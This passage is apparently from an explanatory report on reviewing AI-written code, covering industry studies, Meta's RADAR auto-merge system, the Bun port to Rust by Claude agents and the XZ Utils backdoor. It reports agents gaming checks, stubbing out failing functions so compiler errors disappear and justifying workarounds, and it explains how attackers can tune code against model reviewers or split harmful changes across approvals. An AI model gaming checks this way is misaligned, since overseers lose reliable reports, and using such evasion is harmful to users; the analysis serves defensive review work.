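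These results do not establish that the checks are independent. The validators at Kuaishou were the same model as the reviewer or a close relative. In both studies the code came from existing projects, so neither tested whether a model overlooks more faults in its own code than in someone else's. There are reasons to expect that it would. If a model writes `rate()` to return 20 because percentages are usually written that way, the same model may accept 20 when it reviews the function. Models from different companies have learned from much of the same public code, so using a reviewer from another company may help less than hoped.

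Deliberate attacks make the problem worse. An attacker can privately test harmful code against the public models and revise it until none of them flags it, then open a pull request. The reviewers could then all miss the harmful code, even if their mistakes on ordinary faults are unrelated.

Giving reviewers different context is another way to make their mistakes differ. In Kuaishou's tests, with nearly every slicing method, the same model found some faults that it missed with the other methods. One reviewer could start from the diff and a second from the callers of a changed function.

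A validator can also look for evidence. *CRJudgeBench* (2026) tests whether the technical claim in a review comment is true of the code in its repository, and describes a checker that searches the repository before deciding. If a comment states that `rate()` returns a fraction, the checker can open `discounts.py` and find the 20 instead of relying on how plausible the comment sounds.

Running the program gives evidence that doesn't depend on a model's opinion, but a model still chooses what to test. If the model that wrote `rate()` also writes its test, it may check that a member's rate is 20, and the test will pass. A test that bills a member for an order of 100 and expects a total of 80 will fail, whichever model wrote it.

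## What happens in organisations where AI writes much of the code

In the experiments, researchers chose the code and knew which faults it contained. The evidence from working organisations comes from logs, which record who wrote each pull request, who approved it, how long approval took and whether anyone later undid the change. The logs cover hundreds of thousands of changes made under ordinary deadlines, but nobody chose at random which changes got a careful review. Differences in outcomes may therefore come from the changes themselves rather than from the reviewing.

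### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. The company puts no limit on their use of commercial AI coding tools. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year, and the engineers met the goal in the tenth month. By then the company labelled about 90 percent of its pull requests as AI-written.

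Compared with early 2025, the number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its level, while the number of human reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that got at least one human review fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share that humans commented on fell from about 39 to about 21 percent. The share that got an AI review rose from about 19 to about 84 percent.

Human work increased because the total grew so much, but these shares don't show it. The table below applies the shares to the growth in volume, starting from 100 pull requests. It is a rough calculation from the published figures, not a result from the study.

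| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| A person commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person reviewed without commenting | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |

By this estimate, people reviewed more than twice as many pull requests as before, but the number that no person reviewed grew ninefold. Most of the additional human reviews were approvals without a comment. The median reviewer commented in about three reviews a month throughout, while their silent approvals roughly doubled. Some silent approvals may follow a careful reading that found no problems and others a quick glance, but both look the same in the log.

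### What the company's records can say about cause

To measure the effect of AI on output, the study compared each developer's monthly pull requests before and after that developer started using AI, then subtracted the change among colleagues whose use of AI had stayed the same. This removes the effect of anything that touched everyone in the same month, such as a holiday or the new target. The method assumes that, without AI, the two groups' output would have changed in the same way. The developers who took up AI showed no unusual trend beforehand, which supports the assumption but can't prove it.

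The main estimate is that developers produced 1.46 times as many pull requests at the level of AI use they had reached by April 2026. Other methods gave average effects of 14 to 42 percent, and one of those results was not statistically significant. AI probably raised output, but it is uncertain by how much.

The review figures lack such a comparison. They describe one company over time, and He and colleagues present them only as trends. AI is a plausible cause of the fall in human review, since it helped produce more code than the reviewers could handle. But the company also chose, late in the period, to start sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval. Another company with the same growth in code could have hired more reviewers or merged less.

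This choice seems to have affected waiting times. Among merged pull requests that got a human comment, the slowest tenth took at least 114 hours from first edit to merge at the worst point in 2025. That threshold was still about 73 hours in 2026, compared with 63 before the rush. For all merged pull requests, it peaked at 66 hours and then fell because fewer of them went through careful review.

He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. Reverts, which undo an earlier change, did not become a larger share of pull requests. In the two weeks after merging AI-written code, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature. These measures are crude, and both would miss a bug that made `invoice()` charge a member 99.80 instead of 80 if no customer complained.

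### How Meta merges changes without a human reviewer

At Meta, the number of code changes per developer rose by 51 percent in a year, and Meta attributes more than 80 percent of that growth to AI agents. Meanwhile, the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's response, a system called RADAR that can review and merge a change without waiting for a person.

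1. RADAR sorts changes by author and source. Some come from scripts that make one fixed edit in many places. Meta vets each of these scripts once, and RADAR doesn't have a model review their individual changes. Other scripts use a language model, so their output varies and RADAR checks each change. An AI agent produces further changes from preset prompts called *runbooks*. A runbook qualifies only if its changes caused no incidents in the previous 60 days and people seldom rejected or reverted them.
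2. Fixed rules exclude sensitive changes, such as those to open-source code or to code covered by financial-reporting law.
3. A machine-learning model estimates how likely the change is to cause a *production incident*, a failure in a running service. By default, a human-written change has to be among the safest 5 percent. For trusted runbooks, the limit is usually the safest 50 percent, and for most other AI tools it is the safest 20 percent.
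4. A language model reads the code. It looks for types of edit that are usually safe, such as removing unused code or adding tests, and for warning signs such as logic errors and exposed passwords. It can approve the change only if it finds no warning sign and rates its own confidence at 8 out of 10 or higher.
5. The change also has to pass deterministic checks, which apply fixed rules and involve no judgment by a model. For human-written changes, one of these concerns the results of automated builds and tests.
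6. If everything passes, a change from an automated source merges after a delay, during which a person can still reject it. The author of a human-written change can merge it at once and have a colleague read it later. If the change meets stricter criteria, RADAR drops the later reading too.

A change that fails a check goes to a human reviewer. Meta also sets a daily limit of between 10 and 2,000 merged changes for each runbook.

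RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them when Adams and colleagues wrote their paper. The revert rate was one third of the rate for other changes, and the incident rate was one fiftieth.

### Why the low incident rate says little about the review

RADAR selects changes that are unlikely to cause incidents, so their incident rate would be low under almost any kind of review. Adams and colleagues give the example of a setting at which the risk model flags 10 percent of changes and catches 60 percent of those that cause incidents. We can use these two numbers to calculate how much the selection alone lowers the incident rate.

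```
flagged changes:  60% of incidents / 10% of changes = 6.0
other changes:    40% of incidents / 90% of changes ≈ 0.44
ratio:            6.0 / 0.44 ≈ 13.5
```

The unflagged changes cause incidents at less than a thirteenth the rate of the flagged ones, even if every change gets the same review. RADAR often uses much stricter limits than this and also excludes sensitive code, so selection could account for most of the fiftyfold difference.

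The published rates also divide incidents and reverts by the number of changes RADAR reviewed, and it merged only 62 percent of those. People may have merged some of the rest, but an unmerged change can't cause an incident. If none of the rest were merged, and the comparison group contained only merged changes, the revert rate per merged change would be about 54 percent of the rate for other changes, instead of a third.

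None of this means that RADAR is unsafe, and its low incident rate is good for Meta whatever the cause. But the figures don't show that a model reviews these changes as well as a person would. To test that, Meta could have engineers closely read a random sample of eligible changes. One percent of the merged changes would be about 3,300. If the engineers found no serious faults in that sample, the true rate of serious faults that they could recognize would probably be below 0.1 percent.

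Meta relaxed one limit, from the safest 25 percent of changes to the safest 50 percent. Adams and colleagues report that safety did not get worse, but readers can't check this because they give only overall rates, not separate ones for before and after.

Revert and incident rates are even less useful for detecting deliberate harm. Engineers revert a change when they notice a problem with it, and an incident is a failure that someone has detected. Hidden code that copies customers' data could work perfectly for years without causing a revert or an incident.

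An attacker could also divide the harm among several changes. For example, one change could add the card number to the text that `describe()` returns, supposedly to help support staff, and a later one could write that text to a log. RADAR's model treats added log messages as a safe type of edit, and the second change doesn't mention a card. The model might still flag the first change, because it checks for exposed secrets. But RADAR assesses each change separately, and nothing in Adams and colleagues' description suggests that it checks what several approved changes do together.

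### How people review AI-written pull requests in public

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that AI agents had opened in popular public GitHub repositories. About 61 percent had no recorded review, 23 percent had comments only from AI agents, and 16 percent had some human participation.

Duma and colleagues also compared pull requests from AI agents and humans within repositories that had both. People took part in reviewing 30.1 percent of the agents' pull requests and 30.8 percent of the humans'. The low level of recorded review therefore seems to be normal in these projects, whoever writes the code.

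People did comment differently on AI-written pull requests. Roughly a quarter of their comments were instructions to an agent, such as a request to fix a failed test, compared with under 2 percent on human-written ones. Counting human comments can therefore overstate how much people evaluate the code. It can also understate how much they do, because Duma and colleagues counted a pull request without comments as unreviewed, even if someone had read and approved it.

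### What happens to the comments that AI reviewers write

At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI tools reviewed 84 percent of pull requests by the end of the study. That figure doesn't measure whether anyone acted on the results.

*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 278,790 review conversations, each about a particular block of changed code, from 300 open-source projects up to November 2025. Developers adopted 56.5 percent of the code suggestions from human reviewers and 16.6 percent of those from AI agents. At least 85 percent of the conversations started by AI agents had no comments after the first.

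An older study, *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (Sun, Kuang and colleagues, 2025), found a similar gap. Among review tools popular in January 2025, between 0.9 and 19.2 percent of AI comments led to a change in the code, depending on the tool, compared with 60 percent of human comments. Those tools mostly used models that are now obsolete, but one difference between them is relevant to dividing code for review: the two that commented on whole files had rates of 0.9 and 4.2 percent, while the two that commented on specific blocks had rates of 6.5 and 19.2 percent. Developers can probably use a comment more easily when they can see which lines it concerns, although the tools differed in other ways too.

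Developers may ignore an AI comment because it is wrong, because it is trivial, or because they never read it, and the logs don't record the reason. In laboratory tests, most comments from AI reviewers didn't match a known fault, so ignoring many of them could be sensible. But developers who expect unhelpful comments may also skip the occasional one that matters.

Zhong and colleagues found only 928 conversations in which an AI agent reviewed code written by an AI agent. In 94 percent of these, the agent was reviewing its own code. The sample is small and dates from 2025, but it suggests that projects that used AI to check AI-written code rarely had a different agent review it.

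### AI research repositories

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) examines 2,135 public repositories, most of them from organisations that develop AI. It compares the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were common, with October 2025 to June 2026. By the end of the second period, at least 17 percent of pull requests showed traces of AI use. The true figure is probably much higher, because many tools leave no trace. The median regular contributor was submitting 2.8 times as much code as in early 2024.

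In these repositories, about 80 percent of pull requests without traces of AI still got a formal human review, the same as in 2024. The rate for pull requests with traces was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when Bodkin and colleagues gave more weight to repositories with more contributors and less to those with the most pull requests.

However, human reviewers wrote far fewer comments. By June 2026, AI-written pull requests received 36 percent as many comments per thousand lines from human reviewers as all pull requests had in early 2024, and other pull requests received 46 percent as many. Reviewers may have been paying less attention to each line, but the code may also have become more repetitive, or AI reviewers may have already raised the obvious points.

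Bodkin and colleagues identified 42 accounts that had merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter. These accounts' share of merged pull requests rose from about 5 percent in early 2024 to 15 percent in the spring of 2026. The share of their pull requests that got a human review fell from about half to under 30 percent, but only to about 40 percent in the repositories that were active throughout. The researchers selected the accounts by volume alone, so some of them may use ordinary automation instead of AI.

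### Testing whether anyone can explain the code

Reviews leave records such as approvals and comments, but these don't show whether anybody understands the program. Bodkin and colleagues propose testing this directly at the leading AI companies with what they call a *comprehension audit*.

An independent auditor inside the company picks a *contribution*, such as a new training method or a finished experiment. A contribution can include hundreds of commits in many pull requests. The auditor studies it without telling the people responsible, then calls them at short notice to a meeting that might last up to 90 minutes. There they have to explain what the contribution does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They can use tools to find and display code, but an AI can't answer for them.

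For each important aspect of the contribution, at least one person in the room has to give an adequate answer. If nobody can, the contribution fails, and the company has to hold back any release that depends on it until the team has filled the gap. A team that failed repeatedly would lose its authority to release anything. Nobody would face discipline for a poor answer, because people who fear punishment have a reason to bluff.

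Bodkin and colleagues illustrate this with an invented case. A team has built a program that tests many versions of a model and promotes the one with the best score. The team lead explains the design well and says that the program excludes any test run that stops early. An auditor asks to see the code that does this. A colleague opens it and finds that the program fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so an unfinished run could win. Someone had reviewed every pull request in the project, but nobody knew that the program worked this way.

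The example is a good argument for asking questions about the whole after people have reviewed the parts. It also shows why the follow-up question is necessary, since the lead's first answers were correct.

The audits would rely on sampling. If a share f of contributions would fail and the auditor picks n at random, the chance of finding at least one failure is about 1 − (1 − f)^n.

```
chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − f)^n

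f = 0.25, n = 17:   1 − 0.75^17 ≈ 0.99
f = 0.05, n = 17:   1 − 0.95^17 ≈ 0.58
```

If a company's developers did not understand a quarter of the work they had produced, 17 random audits would almost certainly reveal the problem. But they would probably miss any particular bad contribution. If one of 1,000 contributions contained a backdoor, the audits would have a 1.7 percent chance of including it. Even then, the person who planted it could explain the code better than anyone and leave that part out. The audits would help teams that have lost track of their own code but do little against a dishonest member.

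No company has yet tried this proposal. It would need auditors who are experts and know the company's systems, and such people are scarce. But it would at least set a consequence for failing to understand the code, which counting approvals can't do.

### What developers say and what the logs record

Most of the developers who answered Newman and colleagues' survey said that their reviewing had moved towards design and intent. Leaving the details to AI seems a sensible division of labour, and Zhong and colleagues' records partly fit it. More than 95 percent of the AI agents' comments concerned defects or improvements to the code, while human reviewers also asked questions and explained things to one another. However, because those records compare people with AI, they do not show whether people's reviewing has changed.

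The logs from the company that He and colleagues studied could support a less flattering account. Developers who approve more pull requests without comment might describe this as concentrating on design, and they might be right. Researchers can't tell from logs what developers were thinking about, or from a survey whether they read the code. The logs and the survey also cover different companies, so neither can confirm or refute the other.

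Some developers say they no longer read much code. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote that he barely looks at raw code anymore. This is one person's account, but he has no obvious reason to exaggerate.

### Do organisations split large changes or leave code unread?

At the company that doubled its output, the typical code change got larger, which suggests that the company was not dividing AI-written code into smaller parts so that people could read it more closely. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. The share of pull requests with 500 lines or more rose from 10 to 14 percent, and the share with 10 lines or fewer fell from 31 to 22 percent. At Meta, the number of significant lines per human-written change more than doubled in a year.

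Some companies divide large changes. Salesforce built Prizm to group the edits in long pull requests, and researchers have built many untangling tools. A large pull request organised with such a tool would look just as large in the logs. The size figures therefore show that developers weren't submitting their work in smaller pieces, but reviewers may still have read it that way.

The evidence that companies decide which code goes unread is more direct. Meta built RADAR to make that decision, and the other company let the share of pull requests without human review rise from 11 to 32 percent. Reviewers could use the time saved to read the riskiest changes more closely. Meta says this is its aim, but Adams and colleagues don't measure how carefully engineers read the changes that RADAR sends them. At the other company, the median reviewer commented in about three reviews a month both before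 and after AI took over most of the reviewing.

Two companies and a collection of public projects can't represent the whole industry, but those with good records have mainly responded to more code by choosing what people don't have to read. They make that choice one change at a time, so reviewers may never see a fault that two low-risk changes produce together.

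## How a million-line AI-written change was checked: the port of Bun to Rust

In May 2026, AI agents translated Bun from the programming language Zig to Rust in a single pull request that added 1,009,272 lines. Bun runs JavaScript programs outside the browser and has more than 22 million downloads a month. Anyone reading the whole diff during the 11-day project would have had to read about 92,000 lines a day. Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, explains what he did instead in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026).

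Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. The agents were copies of Anthropic's model, Claude, and for much of the work he used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. He therefore had reasons to present the project favourably, but he also describes several failures, and outsiders have examined Bun's open-source code.

### Staying close to the original

The Zig version had 535,496 lines, not counting comments. Zig programmers have to free memory themselves, and many of Bun's bugs came from using memory after freeing it, freeing it twice or forgetting to free it. Rust's compiler rejects many of these mistakes. Rust also frees memory automatically when the variable that owns it goes out of scope.

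Sumner decided to translate everything at once and to keep the new code as similar to the old as possible. This made review much easier, because a reviewer could compare each Rust file with the Zig file that showed what it should do. The project was an experiment at first. On 5 May, according to heise's *AI Porting*, Sumner said there was a very high chance that he would throw all the code away, but he merged it nine days later.

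### One writer, two reviewers and one fixer

Most of the work went through the same loop. One agent wrote some code, two others looked for reasons it was wrong, and a fourth made the corrections. The reviewers ran in separate context windows, so they didn't see the writer's reasoning. Sumner argues for this separation because an agent, like a person, tends to favor accepting code it has written.

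In the trial run, the reviewers also compared each Rust file with the Zig original and two shared guides, so his statement that a reviewer got the diff "and nothing else" can't have been true at every stage. What reviewers were given probably varied with the task.

As Sumner describes the loop, no agent reviewed the fixer's corrections before they went into the code. The compiler and the tests checked them later, but these can detect only some kinds of mistake.

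### From files to failing tests

The unit of review changed as the program came closer to working.

| Stage | Unit | Main check |
|---|---|---|
| Trial | 3 files | Comparison with the Zig files and the guides |
| Translation | 1,448 files | Two reviewers |
| Compiling | Errors in about 100 crates | The compiler |
| First runs | Crashes, grouped by Bun command | Whether the command worked |
| Local tests | Failing test files, from batches of about 100 | The test suite |
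| Final tests | Failing tests on each platform | The test suite on six platforms |

A *crate* is a package of Rust code that the compiler handles separately. In the compiling stage, a tool listed all the errors in a crate and grouped them by file. The agents then worked through the list. At the peak, 64 agents ran in four copies of the repository.

The first attempt at the full translation failed after about two minutes because the agents shared one copy of the repository. One agent ran a Git command that sets aside uncommitted edits, another ran the command that restores them, and a third reset the files. Sumner banned these commands.

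After the translation stage, agents had reviewed every line, but none of the code worked. The later stages divided the work by running checks, such as the compiler and the tests, and listing the failures. This was efficient because it directed attention to code that was known to be wrong. But code that compiled and passed the tests never appeared on these lists, so an agent might not have looked at it again after the translation stage.

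### Making separate files agree

If hundreds of agents each translate a file, they need to make the same choices wherever the files interact. Before the translation, Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Bun's Zig patterns in Rust. Claude wrote the results into a guide, `PORTING.md` (about 600 lines long, according to Gergely's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*). Among other things, the guide banned several popular Rust libraries because Bun has its own code for what they do.

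The guide couldn't specify how long each piece of memory had to last, because that depends on how the rest of the program uses it. Agents therefore traced the fields of Bun's data structures through the code and recorded their *lifetimes* in a table, `LIFETIMES.tsv`. Two reviewers checked each proposed lifetime. In *Lessons learned*, the GitHub user michaellady (2026) counted 2,253 rows and found that each translating agent was prompted to look up the rows for its own file. The table worked somewhat like a set of contracts between the files.

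(*Lessons learned* is useful but needs some caution. Its author produced it with AI agents two days after the merge, and it includes a correction of one of its own earlier claims.)

The next problem was circular dependencies. Zig had compiled Bun as one unit, so any file could use any other. Sumner wanted about 100 crates so that Rust would compile faster, but Rust doesn't allow two crates to depend on each other. For example, if a billing crate calls a pricing crate that uses a rounding function in the billing crate, a developer can break the circle by moving the rounding function into a third crate that both can use. One group of agents decided where each piece of code in such a circle should go, and another group moved it.

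This exposed about 16,000 compiler errors. The compiler could now check the crates against one another, so it caught calls with the wrong inputs and uses of functions that didn't exist. It would not have caught a mismatch in meaning like the discount fault.

The tests could catch that kind of fault because they ran the whole program. Bun's developers had written them in TypeScript, a language that Bun runs, so the same tests worked whether Bun itself was in Zig or Rust. On Debian Linux, the suite had 60,624 tests with about 1.4 million individual checks. The number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23 in two days. Sumner merged the port after the full suite passed on all six platforms.

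He reports that the agents didn't skip or delete any tests. They did change some, and michaellady argues that this made the suite a moving target. At least one change was probably harmless. A test expected Bun to report an error on a file with 25,000 levels of nesting, because the Zig version ran out of stack space. The Rust version needed less stack space and read the file successfully, so the old test failed. But an agent could also edit a test to hide a fault, so a person should read every change to an existing test.

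### The asynchronous-close bug

Sumner gives three examples of bugs the reviewers caught. One involved a *pipe*, a channel that carries data between two running programs. Here is a simplified version.

```rust
fn close_output(mut pipe: Box<Pipe>) {
    pipe.close(on_pipe_close);    // starts closing the pipe
}                                 // Rust frees the pipe's memory here
```

`Box` means that the variable `pipe` owns the memory. The code compiles and looks tidy, but it goes wrong in four steps.

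1. `close()` gives the pipe's address to libuv, an outside library that handles input and output for Bun.
2. libuv closes pipes *asynchronously*. It keeps the address and finishes the job slightly later.
3. Meanwhile, the function ends, so Rust frees the memory.
4. libuv then uses an address that points to freed memory. When it has finished, it calls `on_pipe_close`, which frees the same memory again.

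Either mistake can crash the program or corrupt its data. The fix was `Box::leak(pipe).close(on_pipe_close)`, which stops Rust from freeing the memory automatically so that `on_pipe_close` can free it instead. A close translation makes this bug easy to introduce, because the same steps would be safe in Zig, which doesn't free memory at the end of a function.

According to Sumner, the reviewer saw only the diff. The fault depends on how libuv behaves, and none of the lines he shows reveal that `close()` finishes later. The model probably learned libuv's rules in training, since the library is widely used and publicly documented, but Sumner didn't test where the knowledge came from.

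If this is right, the same reviewer could easily miss the same fault in a private module. Suppose a company has its own function, `archive(file)`, that keeps the file's address and uses it a minute later. No public text describes `archive()`, so a model that sees only the call would have to guess what it does with the file. The remedy is to give the model either the function's code or a contract such as "the caller must not free the file until archiving has finished".

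Even in the libuv case, the review depended on Bun's own code. The correction would leak the memory unless Bun's `on_pipe_close` function freed it. The diff may have included that function, or the model may have guessed from its name and the usual practice that it freed the memory.

Sumner writes that the reviewers caught many bugs, but he doesn't say how many they missed or how many of their objections were wrong, so we can't tell how often they succeeded. All the agents were Claude, so a writer and its reviewers may have shared some blind spots.

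### Empty functions that compiled

When Sumner told the agents to get all the crates to compile, some agents replaced functions that had errors with *stubs*, which have the right name and inputs but don't do the work. For example, a stub of `total()` might return 0 for every order. The compiler accepts the stub, so the error disappears from the list.

Agents also wrote long comments explaining why their workarounds were acceptable. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and he reports that the stubs and the comments stopped within a few hours.

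He noticed this by reading the agents' output. He could not have seen it from the number of remaining errors, since stubs make that number fall faster. The tests would later have exposed many of the stubs, but not those in code that no test reached.

At least one unfinished piece of code got through. Bun keeps long file names in a list with room for extra blocks, and in the Zig version each block held at least 2,048 names. The Rust translation used 64, labeled in a comment as a placeholder to be replaced with the real value in a later phase. The agents never replaced it, but the code still compiled and passed the tests. As a result, the limit on file names fell from 8.4 million to 270,272, which some real projects exceeded.

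The small blocks also exposed an old error that the agents had faithfully translated from the Zig code. It occurred at the very end of the list of blocks. Hardly any project would have filled enough larger blocks to reach it, but with blocks of 64, real projects did, and Bun crashed. A reviewer looking at the block size could have seen that 64 was provisional, but would also have needed the list's code to see that it could cause a crash.

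### Code that looks the same in both languages

Sumner lists 19 known *regressions*, things that worked before the port but not after it, and says the team has fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. In this simplified example, the program adds a file to a list and checks the result.

```text
Zig:   assert(insertStale(file) == expected);
Rust:  debug_assert!(insert_stale(file) == expected);
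```

The Zig line always adds the file. Rust removes the entire `debug_assert!` line from release builds, the versions that users install, so those builds never added the file. As a result, pages sometimes failed to update when a developer edited them. The problem did not occur in debug builds.

Comparing the two files side by side is unlikely to reveal this mistake because the lines match. The reviewer has to know this difference between the languages and notice that the check has a side effect. A porting guide is a good place to warn about this, since the same mistake is possible wherever the old program used `assert`.

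Another regression involved text with an odd number of bytes in a format that uses two or more bytes per character. The Zig version ignored the last byte, but the Rust version crashed. *Lessons learned* recommends running the old and new programs on the same inputs and comparing the results, as well as running the existing tests. That could plausibly have found this fault, since about half of randomly chosen lengths are odd. The method suits a port especially well because nobody has to write the expected results by hand. They come from the old program, so they include its bugs.

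The team found further problems soon after the merge. One pull request dealt with 36 security findings, though it's unclear from michaellady's account how many came from the port. Fixes evidently need their own review, since the team dropped three automatic ones from this pull request. One would have made the program use freed memory, another stored a short-lived value where the program expected a permanent one, and the third didn't solve the problem.

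### Were the tests enough?

Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, makes the strongest objection in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026). Sumner wanted to leave Zig because Bun kept having memory bugs, which its test suite had failed to prevent. Kelley asks why anyone should trust the same suite to catch bugs in a million lines of new, unreviewed code.

He is right that the test suite was not sufficient, since it missed all 19 regressions. It was probably weakest on memory faults that depend on timing, such as several of the old bugs and the asynchronous-close bug. A test can pass even though the program uses freed memory, because that memory often keeps its old contents for a while.

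But the port had an easier standard to meet than Kelley's question implies. The test suite had to show only that the new version behaved like the old one, not that Bun was free of bugs, and it is much better evidence of the first than of the second. Sumner also relied on Rust's compiler, which catches some of the memory faults that the tests had missed. *The Bun in Rust Response Andrew Kelly Should Have Written* (2026), a reply to Kelley, defends the port on similar grounds and cites the guides, the trial run and the reviewers as signs of careful engineering.

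Whether the code was "unreviewed" depends on what counts as a review. Two agents reviewed every line of the first translation. Sumner checked that the reviewing agents were catching real differences, and he read "a lot of the code" himself, but it is unclear how much of the new code he or anyone else has read. According to michaellady, no person formally approved the pull request. It would therefore fail a rule that requires a second person to approve each change.

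Kelley and Sumner also disagree about whether the team tested the Zig version by *fuzzing*, which means feeding a program large numbers of generated inputs. Sumner writes that the team fuzzed it around the clock, while Kelley says the team told him that it wasn't fuzzing anything. Neither provides records. Both men have an interest in how people see the port, and Kelley had fallen out with Sumner and had Zig's reputation to defend.

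The port has worked fairly well in use. Anthropic's Claude Code has run on it since 17 June, and Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, found the names of 563 Rust files inside his copy. Prisma, a database company, chose the port for a new service after running its own tests. The first stable release came out by late August. Widespread use tends to expose crashes, but it is less likely to reveal rare faults or hidden behaviour.

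### When "safe" is a promise

In Rust, programmers have to mark code as `unsafe` if it does something with memory that the compiler can't check. The rest is *safe* code, and no safe caller should be able to corrupt memory by misusing a safe function. Reviewers can then read much less, because they can concentrate on the unsafe parts, but this works only if the safe functions actually meet that requirement.

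Two days after the merge, *Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026) summarized a bug report about a function that broke this contract. `PathString::init` stored the address of a piece of text but not how long the text would exist. A caller could free the text and then use its address without a compiler error. A reviewer who trusted that the function was safe could think each caller was correct. The proposed fix was to mark the function as unsafe, which would make anyone who called it responsible for keeping the text in memory while its address was in use.

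A week after the merge, the team published Bun's AI-generated *Rust codebase audit* (2026). It counted 13,365 unsafe blocks and estimated that the team could replace about 9,300 of them with safe code. Its plan started with fixing the functions wrongly labeled safe. That seems the right priority, since a reviewer can search for the word `unsafe`, but that search won't show which functions are mislabeled.

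The critical blog post *slopcoding at 90k github stars* reports about 13 unsafe blocks per 1,000 lines in Bun, compared with about 7 in Deno, another program that runs JavaScript and is partly written in Rust. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Bun, because Deno keeps much of its riskiest code in a separate package. Still, the port did not yet have all the protection that Rust was chosen to provide.

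### A codebase with rules from the start

Bun's developers had to untangle the circular dependencies after years of letting any file use any other. A team at OpenAI avoided that problem in a program that its Codex agents wrote. Ryan Lopopolo, who works at OpenAI and so also has an interest in the result, describes the project in *Harness engineering* (2026). The team started with an empty repository in August 2025 and had about a million lines five months later, none typed by a person.

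Each area of the program has the same layers, such as data types, configuration, services and user interface. Code in one layer may depend on other layers in only one direction. Features that every area needs, such as logging in, come through a single interface called Providers. Automatic checks reject any change that breaks these rules, and the error messages include instructions for the agent on how to correct it. Lopopolo writes that a company would normally put off such strict rules until it had hundreds of engineers, but that a company using agents needs them early.

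These rules make the code easier to review in parts. Only the layers on one side of a service can depend on it directly, so when someone changes the service, the reviewer knows where to look for affected code. The rules also prevent circular dependencies between layers. But they don't ensure that the parts agree, so they wouldn't catch the discount fault. The team requires agents to check the form of data where it enters a part of the program, but that would catch the fault only if someone had specified the permitted range.

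The work also came in smaller pieces than Bun's, in about 1,500 pull requests averaging roughly 670 lines each, not counting lines that agents later deleted. Even so, at the reported rate of 3.5 pull requests per engineer per day, each engineer would have had to review more than 2,300 lines a day to cover everything. The team made human review optional and left nearly all reviews to agents.

Agents copied poor patterns already in the code, and for a time the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up. The engineers then wrote their preferences down as rules and had agents look for violations and propose repairs. A person can review most of these repairs in under a minute. Hundreds of people at OpenAI have used the program, but Lopopolo doesn't report how many faults those people found. He writes that the team doesn't yet know whether the structure will stay coherent over several years.

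## A backdoor spread over several parts of a project: XZ Utils, 2024

Bun's reviewers were looking for honest mistakes. In XZ Utils, someone deliberately divided harmful code among parts of the project that people normally review separately, and for about a month nobody recognized how the parts worked together.

XZ Utils is a free set of data-compression programs that includes a library called liblzma. Nearly every Linux distribution, such as Debian or Fedora, includes it. On 29 March 2024, Andres Freund, a Microsoft developer who works on the PostgreSQL database, announced in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024) that the two latest releases contained a *backdoor*, a hidden way into a system. On affected machines, anyone with the attacker's secret key could run commands through the remote-login server without logging in. The bad releases had mostly reached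 test versions of Linux, and LWN's *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure* reported that the backdoor was apparently caught before it could be used.

The releases came from a maintainer who used the name Jia Tan. Russ Cox reconstructed the history in *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024). Jia Tan sent a harmless first patch in October 2021. The next year, accounts that appear nowhere else on the internet complained about slow progress and pressed Lasse Collin, who ran the project unpaid, to share control. By the end of 2022, Jia Tan could edit the repository directly.

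Analysts of the case treat it as the work of people, and none claims that AI wrote any of the code. Freund thought it unlikely that an outsider had broken into the maintainer's computer, because the same account had discussed the "fixes" on several mailing lists. Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2024), in *On the critical path to implant backdoors*, speculate that a well-funded organization was behind the backdoor. The case matters here because an AI agent could also divide harmful code among several parts of a project.

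### The parts and how they fitted together

| Part | Where it was | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Test data | Two compressed files in the public repository | Held the harmful machine code |
| Build instructions | Only in the archives that Jia Tan released | Added that code to the library |
| A startup feature | The library's ordinary source code | Let the added code run early |
| The login server | Debian, Fedora and some other distributions | Loaded the library |

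The second part depended on the old custom of publishing release archives. A project's repository holds the code that developers edit, but many C projects also publish a release archive, which adds generated build files that make the program easier to compile. Most distributions built XZ Utils from this archive. According to Collin's statement, *xz backdoor*, the code that triggered the backdoor was never in the repository, and without it the test files did nothing.

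The startup feature arrived in June 2023 from a different account with no other history. It let the library choose the fastest version of a function whenever a program loaded it, which is an ordinary optimization. The next month, Jia Tan asked Google's OSS-Fuzz, a fuzzing service for open-source programs, to switch the feature off in its tests. Lins and colleagues report that a bot labelled the request ready to merge because it came from a recognized maintainer. Cox notes that the request may have been innocent.

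OpenSSH, the login server, doesn't use liblzma itself, but several distributions had modified it to report its status to systemd, the program that starts other programs on most Linux machines. The library that sends those reports used liblzma, so the login server loaded the compression library too. From there, the backdoor replaced a function that checks login keys.

XZ's maintainers, the distributions' packagers and OpenSSH's developers each had reason to look at only some of this.

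### Reading the diffs

People can't read a diff of a compressed file. Long before Jia Tan arrived, XZ's documentation also included a warning that people had made many of the test files by hand and that no better source for them existed. A reviewer who asked where the new files came from could have received the same explanation.

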